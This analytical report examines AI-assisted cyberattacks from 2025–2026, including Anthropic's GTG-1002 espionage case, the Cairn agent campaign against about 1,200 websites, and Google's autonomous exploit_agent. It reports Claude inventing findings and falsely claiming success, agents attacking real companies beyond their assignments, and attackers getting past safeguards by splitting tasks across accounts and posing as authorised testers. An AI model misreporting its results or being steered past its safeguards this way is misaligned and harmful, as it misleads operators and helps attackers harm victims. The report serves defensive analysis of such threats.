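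The research model's scan comes closest to providing the missing number, with one company compromised out of roughly 9,000 targets. But scanning a target is not a serious attempt to break in, and the model stopped once it had found a victim. The figure is more useful for judging how easily an agent can find somebody to attack. Scanning takes little effort, so one victim in 9,000 could be enough for a criminal who does not care who the victim is. The figure is little help in estimating how likely an attacker is to break into a company like Brindle after choosing it specifically.

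AISI's report has less of this bias because it lists actions whether or not they worked. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and its most serious attempts failed. In Anthropic's report, the same model appears once, in an attack that succeeded. Read alone, Anthropic's report could easily make Mythos 5 seem very dangerous to real targets, and AISI's could make it seem mostly harmless, but the difference may come largely from what each organisation counted.

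Criminals would also work under different conditions. The models ran without the safeguards on public products, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never on sale. The accidents therefore overstate the danger of an attack by an ordinary customer. However, the agents attacked real companies only because they were looking for a flag or a set of answers. A criminal could choose vulnerable targets and would have no reason to stop after learning they were real.

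## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using Claude Code to steal secrets from companies and government agencies. Claude did most of the hands-on hacking, while people built the system around it, chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work became the best-known figure from the campaign, but it is unclear what it measures.

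### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly said in its opening that at least 30 organisations were breached, when that was roughly the number targeted.

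If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six. Even rough success rates are rarely available for real operations, and one could not be calculated from Anthropic's report on its own accidents. But this rate is an imperfect measure of what Claude could do, because people picked the targets, Anthropic banned the accounts during the campaign, and there may have been intrusions that Anthropic could not confirm.

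Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress more detail under oath in December 2025. The hearing record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his reasons for blaming China. He said the group used its own sophisticated network to hide, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its operators worked Chinese business hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. The working hours are weak evidence because anyone can imitate them. The technical evidence is probably stronger, but Anthropic has not published enough of it for outsiders to judge.

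Graham also said that GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack among many accounts, so that each task looked harmless on its own, and by pretending to do authorised security testing. This deception was deliberate, unlike the faulty prompts in Anthropic's later accidents. Anthropic took up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack to notice.

### What people did at each stage

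Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. The framework was a scaffold that divided each attack into tasks for several copies of Claude, tracked progress over several days, and connected the model to scanners, password crackers and other tools. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

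| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Built the framework, invented the cover story, chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the results |
| Exploitation | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Movement inside the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
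| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Handover | Documented the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic gives typical times for two of these stages. In one example of exploitation, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In an example of theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. An operator attacking Brindle could have started the agent in the morning, read its findings on the remote-access program after lunch, and approved the attack within minutes.

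The approvals did not cover every risky step. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account and downloaded the data before the operator reviewed the findings. Creating the account was risky because a good security team would notice a new account that nobody in the company had asked for.

It is unclear whether Claude needed these approvals or the operators wanted them. Graham testified that the attack fundamentally required a person at several points, because the models asked for permission before going further. But people designed the framework, and a spy agency might insist on approving an attack on a foreign government however good the model's judgement was. To judge how much the operators contributed, we would need to know how often they rejected or changed Claude's proposals, since two to ten minutes is long enough to do that or to approve them unchanged. The operators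 added little to the attack's success if they approved everything, but may have kept it from failing if they turned down half of the proposals.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives reason to think that people were needed at the time. It describes the models of late 2025 as good at individual commands but much weaker at sustaining a plan or abandoning one that had failed. The best model solved 82 per cent of Cybench tasks in November 2025, up from 10 per cent in early 2024, yet people still set the campaign's goals and checked the output. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that Cybench scores are a poor guide to performance on a live network.

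### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic has described AI's share of the work in several ways. According to the full report, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of "tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". According to Anthropic's summary post of the same title (2025), AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. Graham gave the percentage as a share of campaign tasks in his written testimony, and as a share of the work that had previously required humans in his spoken testimony.

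These descriptions mean different things. Choosing a target is part of a campaign, but it is arguably strategy rather than tactical work. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's speed, number of requests and patterns of activity, and did not specify a unit of work.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. In the exploitation example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude, grouped into five tasks, and two by the operator (reviewing the findings and approving the attack). These are some ways to calculate Claude's share:

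| What is counted | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Individual actions | 14 of 16, or 88 per cent |
| Tasks, with each of the operator's actions as one task | 5 of 7, or 71 per cent |
| Working time | 86 to 99 per cent |
| Decisions to launch the attack | 0 per cent |

Anthropic may not have used any of these methods to calculate its figure, and they all leave out the time spent building the framework. If Claude spent 10 hours on each of 30 targets and the operator spent half an hour on each, Claude would have done 300 of 315 hours, or 95 per cent. If building the framework took a programmer four 40-hour weeks, including that time would lower Claude's share to 63 per cent. The share would rise again with every new target, since the group only had to build the framework once, so the same system can look more autonomous merely because its owners use it more.

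An agent's share of the work can also rise because it is inefficient, since trying a thousand useless passwords counts as more work than finding the right one immediately. Hackers also had automatic scanners long before language models, so part of what Claude did may have replaced a script rather than a person. After the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told fellow professionals that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to intervene, according to CyberScoop.

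Anthropic also estimated the uplift, which is what a defender would most like to know. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one human operator using AI could do the work of a ten-person team. This nearly restates the percentage of the work done by AI. If AI does a share *a* of the work and a person does the rest, one person can handle 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before, which is five times as much at 80 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent. This assumes that all of the AI's work is useful and that supervising it creates no extra work, and the second assumption was certainly false here.

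Another popular figure, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", also comes from the summary post. If a campaign means an attack on one organisation, 30 targets could have required 120 to 180 human decisions, although most attacks presumably failed before reaching the later ones. If it means the whole operation, people were far less involved. The stages described in the full report suggest the first reading.

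Anthropic first wrote in its summary post that Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person typing commands couldn't work that fast, but an ordinary script easily could, so the speed alone does not show that a model was making the decisions.

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation more modestly, as "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". These labels seem about right, since GTG-1002 belongs at the middle level of autonomy, where AI runs whole stages between human decisions.

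### Invented findings

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also claimed to have succeeded when it had not. Anthropic published no error rate but said the operators had to check all of Claude's results carefully.

On a CTF task, a false claim of success does almost no harm, because the grading program just gives it no points. An attacker has no grading program and often has to check the claim on the victim's own systems. Suppose Claude reports passwords for all forty of Brindle's employees, but only ten of them work. The operator has to try them to find out which, and thirty failed logins might finally lead the contractor to look at the logs.

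Mistakes also affect later work. An agent that wrongly treats a server as under its control may spend hours planning around it. In espionage, mistakes can still do harm after the break-in, because an analyst who trusts Claude's summary might pass on something that was never in the stolen files.

Checking the AI's claims uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. If each of 30 targets produced 20 claims, and each claim took five minutes to check, the operator would need 50 hours, more than a normal working week. Faster agents would only increase the number of claims waiting to be checked.

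Software can check some of a model's claims. GTG-1002's framework tested exploits by seeing whether the target's machine sent a signal back to the attackers, which a model can't produce just by claiming success. It is much harder to write a program that recognises whether a document is secret or valuable. Anthropic considered invented findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was fair in 2025, but they were always less of an obstacle for attackers who only needed access than for spies who had to know what they had stolen.

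### What researchers doubted

Many security researchers disliked the report, chiefly because they could not check it. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who goes by djnn complained that Anthropic had not even named the tools the attackers used.

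Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs it had agreements with. This may have protected some of the targets, but it did not make the public report more credible. SC Media pointed out that confirmation from victims, governments or other investigators can take a long time, so its absence in the first weeks was not strong evidence against Anthropic.

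Indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They could have helped a victim confirm a break-in, but not shown whether a person or a model chose each step. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, about another group it believed to be Chinese. Volexity supplied indicators but had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the attacks, whereas Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude directly. To check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, outsiders would need a good sample of Anthropic's logs of that use, including the failures.

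Beaumont also objected that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that security products already detect. Daniel Card, another security professional, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. He told his followers that many organisations could not keep their servers patched and that attackers were already wrecking them with simple scripts.

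Anthropic claimed that one operator could run ordinary attacks on many targets at once, not that the techniques were new. Graham told Congress that they were not new, and the full report describes the tools as mostly open-source. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter who testified at the same hearing, agreed that the ability to coordinate attacks in this way was the important change. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale but asked whether that was enough to make hackers prefer it to other kinds of automation. Beaumont's objection is reassuring for well-run organisations, whose existing defences should still work against a faster attacker, but much less so for Brindle, which was already vulnerable to ordinary techniques and could only hope that nobody would attack it.

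Others attacked Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have something to gain, because showing that its product was dangerous also made it look impressive, and Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips away from China. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta published open models. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before anyone noticed, and that the product kept making things up. It would probably have left out these admissions if it had invented the story as advertising. The basic story is credible, but the percentage deserves more caution because only Anthropic could calculate it.

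It is also unclear why Chinese spies would use an American model that its maker could monitor. A simple explanation, which Graham also gave, is that Claude was better than the models they had in China. Saade suggested instead that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington, but that is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than locking the victims' files, and demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

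Claude studied the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes to match. GTG-1002 did not need this part of the attack chain because it was a group of spies. The criminal also found victims by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, including thousands of remote-access services. A company like Brindle is much more likely to face this type of attacker than a spy with a list of 30 important targets.

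Anthropic changed its description of how autonomous the earlier operation was. In August, it said Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", and Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports. In November, to explain what was new about GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. These descriptions could both be true if the criminal sat at the keyboard but left many choices to Claude. But because the same company described the same operation so differently, terms like "end-to-end" are of little use for comparing cases.

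### Anthropic's later reports

Both operations used 2025 models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases up to August 2026. It found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state spies to individuals. Anyone can now download a framework such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had to build. Klein called this the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, but it has become the easiest to copy, and that change did not require a better model.

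A French-speaking activist working alone with stolen access to Claude got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. That is a third of the targets, compared with perhaps a sixth for GTG-1002, but the two sets of targets were so different that the comparison is weak evidence about progress. The activist used ordinary versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no hacking operations that used its more capable Mythos-class models.

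Some attackers have also automated part of the checking. A Russian-speaking criminal group had its software re-test whether each reported way in really worked before adding it to the results. Anthropic still found people choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money, although some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved. (Two months later, Google reported the first attack pipeline without a person, which comes up later.)

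In the new report, Anthropic publishes indicators for several cases, which answers one of the old complaints. The report also separates autonomy from harm more clearly than the 2025 reports did. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation. AI made attacks cheaper and let one operator run more of them, but the damage to each victim depended on other things, such as what the attacker found and wanted. An attacker who gets Brindle's customer records has the same records whether 20 or 90 per cent of the attack was automated.

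## One operator's AI agents against 1,200 websites

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 was hard to check because outsiders could not see the logs. In October 2026, a security researcher described another attacker, whose working records could be read by anyone on the internet who knew where to look. Because these records include failures as well as successes, they allow a rough estimate that AI agents get into about one real website in twelve, at about $50 per break-in. They contain much less evidence about whether the attacker gained anything from it.

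Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, reported for Reuters that a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites between 25 September and mid-October. Most of the sites were online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the home appliance maker SharkNinja.

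### How the researcher could watch

The hacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) describes it as a general problem-solving engine that people also use for penetration testing. The operator gives each project a starting point and a goal. Agents post every fact they discover on a shared board and use the facts already there to decide what to try next. Cairn can run without human help, but the operator can also add hints to the board. Cairn's author, who goes by le1xia0, says it was not meant for attacks.

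Operators control Cairn through a web page. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb (2026), a developer who ran a copy, notes that Cairn ships without authentication. An operator who puts the page online without protecting it exposes everything the agents have found.

Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, searched for such pages after another company reported in September that criminals were using Cairn. From about 2 October he found more than 20 control panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 projects, seemed to belong to the same Chinese-language operation.

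This method only finds careless attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels, but he assumes that state hackers know how to secure a dashboard. The operation also may not have been one person's work. Satter writes of a single hacker, while Fagerland calls the 14 panels an "activity cluster" and refers to both an actor and a group.

NorForge sells security services and benefits from attention, as Anthropic did in 2025. But Reuters independently reviewed the attacker's records and identified victims NorForge had not named. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was still investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. This is far more outside confirmation than GTG-1002's campaign received in its first weeks.

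### What the agents did

The operator's instructions outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. According to a typical task, the targets were real shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, and software had checked that a customer could place an order. Somebody had therefore chosen the targets for their value, apparently with a good deal of automation, but the description does not mention any known weakness. This makes the success rate more informative, because an attacker who starts with a list of unpatched servers should succeed much more often.

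*ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026) reports that successful projects took just under 23 hours on average and that some projects ran for more than five days. The average excludes failed projects. A shop with someone watching its logs would have had most of a day to notice the probing.

The agents sometimes kept trying after the obvious way in failed. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched old records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Satter that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it took more than running other people's tools. By contrast, ARTEMIS, the agent on the university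 network, tended to report a minor finding and move on. But one impressive case among 1,200 is little evidence of how the typical attempt went.

On some sites the agents left a *webshell*, a small program on a web server that lets an outsider send it files or commands. The attacker can use it to return even after the shop has repaired the flaw that let the agents in. NorForge found a working webshell on the site of a hardware-parts vendor.

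The agents also left hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets on the attackers' own panels, where NorForge found them. An automatic check confirmed that 11 per cent were valid. The rest may have been out of date, wrong, or of a kind the tool couldn't check. Anyone else who found the panels could have used the valid ones, so a victim might now face more than one intruder.

### One site in twelve, at $50 each

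The agents succeeded against a hundred of the 1,200 websites, or 8.3 per cent. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, which comes to about $4 for each target and $50 for each success.

These numbers don't give an exact success rate, because the 1,200 are sites and the 100 are companies, and a company can own several sites. If the agents broke into 150 sites belonging to those 100 companies, the success rate per site would be 12.5 per cent. NorForge counted 1,100 projects, and EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that this tally is separate from Reuters' count of sites. Some attempts may also still have been running when Reuters counted, and a few could have succeeded later.

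Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge estimated an average cost of about $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10 per cent. That implies a cost of about $50 per successful project. NorForge had no bills and no record of how many tokens the agents used, and different groups of attackers defined success differently. The $50 also leaves out servers, target selection and the operator's own time.

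A cost of $5 per project could be plausible if the attacker used a cheap model. It works out at 22 cents an hour if failed projects ran about as long as successful ones, whereas the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour. But the cost depends heavily on the model, and AISI estimated only $1.19 for a full run of its company range with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Antipov, the workflow names suggest that this attacker used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Code. Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in the trial by Yu and colleagues. If the attacker used it that way, Claude itself may have played no part in the attacks, in which case Anthropic's safeguards on the model would not have affected them.

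The largest uncertainty is probably the number of successes, since most of them rest on what the agents recorded. GTG-1002's agents sometimes claimed to have succeeded when they had not. NorForge confirmed the parts vendor's case directly, and four companies acknowledged incidents, but most of the others did not reply to Reuters. The following table shows how much the results would change under different assumptions:

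| Assumption | Success rate | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 breaches, 1,200 sites, $5,000 | 8.3 per cent | $50 |
| NorForge's estimates per project | 10 per cent | $50 |
| A fifth of the 100 breaches are false | 6.7 per cent | $63 |
| Half of the 100 breaches are false | 4.2 per cent | $100 |
| The agents used ten times as many tokens | 8.3 per cent | $500 |

Even the cost in the last row is low. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester, $50 buys 50 minutes of work and $500 buys a little over eight hours. I would not put much weight on the exact figure of $50, but the conclusion that break-ins of this kind have become very cheap would hold even if that figure were far off.

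### Any shop, or one shop in particular

A success rate of 8 per cent, though poor for a penetration tester, is enough for a criminal who wants payment data from any source. If each target independently has a one in twelve chance of being breached, the chance of at least one break-in after *n* targets is 1 − (11/12)^*n*. That is 8 per cent after one target, 65 per cent after 12 and 95 per cent after 35. Attacking 35 targets would cost less than $150. The attacker does not need to know in advance which shops are weak, or to find out why the other attacks failed.

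Such a campaign covers the cost of its tokens if the average break-in brings in more than $50. If better security cut the success rate to 1 per cent, the break-even point would rise to about $420. That is still far less than GTG-2002 demanded from its victims, which started at $75,000, though the victims may not have paid. Defenders as a group would have to become extremely good before attackers stopped trying. An individual shop has an easier task, since it only has to be among the eleven in twelve that the agents fail to enter.

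Suppose an attacker wants only Brindle's customer records. If Brindle is about as secure as the average target, one attempt has an 8 per cent chance of success. Whether more attempts would help depends on why the agents fail. If they fail through bad luck, such as overlooking a page they would find on another day, twelve attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But perhaps one shop in twelve has a flaw these agents can exploit, and the others have none. The agents would then get in on the first attempt or never, and the attacker could spend $5,000 on Brindle and get nothing.

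The campaign's totals fit both explanations equally well, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. Researchers could measure this by running the same agents repeatedly, with the owners' permission, against sites the agents had failed to break into once. Repeated attempts on one company are also riskier for an attacker, because each failure may alert its defenders.

Attackers with chosen targets have sometimes done much better than 8 per cent. GTG-1002 got into perhaps one target in six. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn to gain access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Those attackers may have used stronger models, spent more on each target or given their agents more help, so agents may do better against a particular victim than they did in the shop campaign.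 *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes another case, in which Cairn's agents failed for a day and then exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging program.

### A way in, but perhaps no money

Fagerland told Satter that commercially available agents could now carry out complex intrusions "from start to finish" (Satter's paraphrase) without human intervention. The evidence supports this fairly well for getting into a site, but not for the rest of the attack chain, because many of these projects ended with control of a server.

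Control of a server can give an attacker little of value. SharkNinja said the agents had entered a standalone site that held only product support information. Deere said it had found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but these statements fit the way the agents worked. An agent that fails to break into a company's online shop but finds a forgotten server elsewhere may still meet its goal. To steal card numbers, it would then have to get from that server to the payment system, which may be on a separate network or belong to a different company.

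Reuters could not determine how much data the attackers took, if any, and nobody has shown that they made money. NorForge thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to profit later, but there is no stated motive in the instructions on the panels. If NorForge is right, the lack of known theft in October is not very reassuring, because the webshells may be there for a later crime. The operator could also sell the access to somebody else.

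Other criminals have completed more steps of an attack. One hacker Fagerland observed stole a large collection of card data, and another told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, though Satter does not report that they succeeded. So agents' work can lead to theft, but the 100 breached companies do not amount to 100 completed crimes, and the $50 figure estimates only the cost of getting in.

### How much did the operator do?

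*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, calls hackers "AI agent babysitters" in its summary line. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that models had become better at hacking and more autonomous. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, stressed that agents can work day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost. He cited the $50 figure, so some of the uncertainty about that figure also applies to his argument.

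Fagerland had assumed that hacking agents would need at least some supervision, but now thinks the technology has advanced enough that they don't. The size of the campaign gives this view some support. To attack 1,200 sites in three weeks, the operator had to start about 57 attacks a day. If each took 23 hours, about 55 were running at any moment, too many for one person to follow closely.

Brief supervision is harder to rule out. In Anthropic's example of exploitation, GTG-1002's operator spent two to ten minutes on a target. For this operator's 57 sites a day, ten minutes each would take nine and a half hours, but two minutes each would take less than two hours. This operator could also have looked only at the successes, about five a day. That would leave plenty of time to add hints to promising projects, restart stuck ones, or take over by hand once the agents had opened a way in. It is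 unclear how much of this the operator did.

As with GTG-1002's framework, the operator had to do most of the preparation only once. Attacking another thousand shops would then cost about $4,000 in tokens, whether or not anyone has found a way to profit from the first hundred.

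## Exploits written and launched without a person

The records of the Cairn campaign do not show how often its operator stepped in. In November 2026, Google reported on another system, exploit_agent, that attacks websites without waiting for anyone's approval. It watches for patches, works out which flaw each one fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. A few weeks before Google's report, developers had patched two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and the mass break-ins many people expected did not happen.

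### From an intercepted zero-day to an unattended pipeline

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A group of criminals planned to use it on many targets at once. The exploit got around two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, such as a code from a phone) in a popular program for administering computers, but the attackers still needed a valid password for each target. Google alerted the program's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

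Google inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and used a model to write the code. Google was highly confident that AI had helped with both. The type of flaw somewhat supports the view that AI helped find it. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's security rule. Traditional tools mostly look for crashes and would miss such a mistake, while a language model can detect that the code doesn't do what its author intended.

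People planned this attack and would have run it. The same report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits that target them. The group was already using AI to build up a stock of these n-day exploits, but people still gave the model its tasks.

By September, AI agents were doing more of the attack. Google's report that month described attackers who used agents to steal credentials in under six hours, as Riley notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the report also described a Chinese-linked espionage group that had built an automated pipeline for breaking into networks and for the steps that follow. The group could switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex. But Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous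 pipeline against real targets.

Two months later it had, but the change may have been less sudden than the two reports suggest. Google found exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed to the internet, so the system could have been running before September without Google knowing.

### Why patches suit an automated attacker

exploit_agent combines several AI agents, which use both commercial frontier models and models on the operator's own machines. It continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. From the difference it infers what was wrong with the old version, and it then drafts an exploit and runs it.

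To find a zero-day, an attacker has to search a whole program that may not contain a usable flaw. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs. With an n-day, somebody else has already found the flaw, and the patch may change only a few lines. For example, if the new version of a shop program checks that an order number is a number, the old version probably didn't. Google believes attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days because the amount of code to study is limited.

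Software can also check whether an exploit works, as it did in GTG-1002's framework. An attacker can try the exploit on a private copy of the old version, and a program can detect whether the copy ran the attacker's command.

An n-day works on fewer sites as people install the patch, so attackers benefit from speed. Suppose half of the sites that are still vulnerable install it each week. An attacker who is ready after one day can still attack 91 per cent of them, but one who needs three weeks can attack only 12.5 per cent. Brindle, which had left a patch uninstalled for three weeks, would be in that 12.5 per cent, so slow attackers could already reach it. Automation makes more difference to companies that patch within a week or two, which used to be fast enough to avoid many attacks.

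John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### What Google found on the server

The server held data from victims, from which Google judged that the operators were most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. Google did not name a group, but it concluded from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. One comment was an instruction to enter the access keys for the models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant talking to its user, so a model may have helped to write the framework too, but one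 attacker could also have written it for another.

Accounts differ on how much the system did alone. Otto says there was no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. He quotes a narrower claim from Google, that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers gaining access but not the later steps. The scripts for those steps were on the same server, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person ran them.

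Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google put the threat at Stage 5 on its own scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is compatible with exploits being written and launched without a person if the operator starts the system and collects the results but approves nothing in between.

Someone still had to build the framework, get access to the models and decide which applications to watch, and would have to sell or use whatever the system stole. Someone also seems to have preferred French sites. exploit_agent ran the part of the attack chain between a patch and a break-in without a person, which no earlier system in Google's reports had done. There is much less evidence that it ran the whole chain, from choosing a target to making money.

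It is also hard to tell how well the system worked. According to Matthews, Google did not disclose how many organisations it successfully attacked. The Cairn panels recorded failures, which allowed a rough success rate, but Google has published no count of exploit_agent's attempts. The victim data shows that the operator got into some systems, though some of it could have come from guessed passwords rather than exploits the agents wrote.

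Google has a commercial interest in the subject, and its summary page, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes its AI security product. One exposed server is weak evidence of a new era, though Google's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the server existed.

### Speed and noise

Google found that autonomous frameworks are fast but leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. This fits the results from *AgentCyberRange*, where agents repeatedly set off honeypots, and from Hugging Face, where most of the agents' thousands of actions failed. An agent with no reason to be careful will try whatever might work, and many of its failed attempts are logged.

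The finding may partly reflect which attackers Google can see. Quiet pipelines are less likely to be reported, so the known ones will tend to be noisy even if others are not. The exposed server, rather than noise on a victim's network, revealed exploit_agent.

Noise also helps defenders only if they react in time. In late August 2026, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program for managing office printing. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Riley reports that four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. From one machine they had entered, they gained administrator rights over the victim's network within minutes. A contractor who reads Brindle's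 logs two days a week would find clear evidence of such an attack, but only after it was over.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. Those who left the bugs unfixed had assumed that exploits would stay as hard to write as they were in 2024.

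The first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Amazon also detected exploitation before the announcement. Whittaker suggests that highly skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently.

Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the announcement, and Otto reports that most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. On 23 October, Kovacs reported that the operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks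 (*Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, 2026), but nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in.

The first solid evidence of success came from decoy servers that Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had deliberately made easy to exploit. He recorded 35 attacks that gained control of them, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This shows that some attackers had a working exploit, but not that it would work on an ordinary website. Another laboratory's decoys had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses.

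As of 26 October, there were still no reports of mass exploitation. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but had since withdrawn the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

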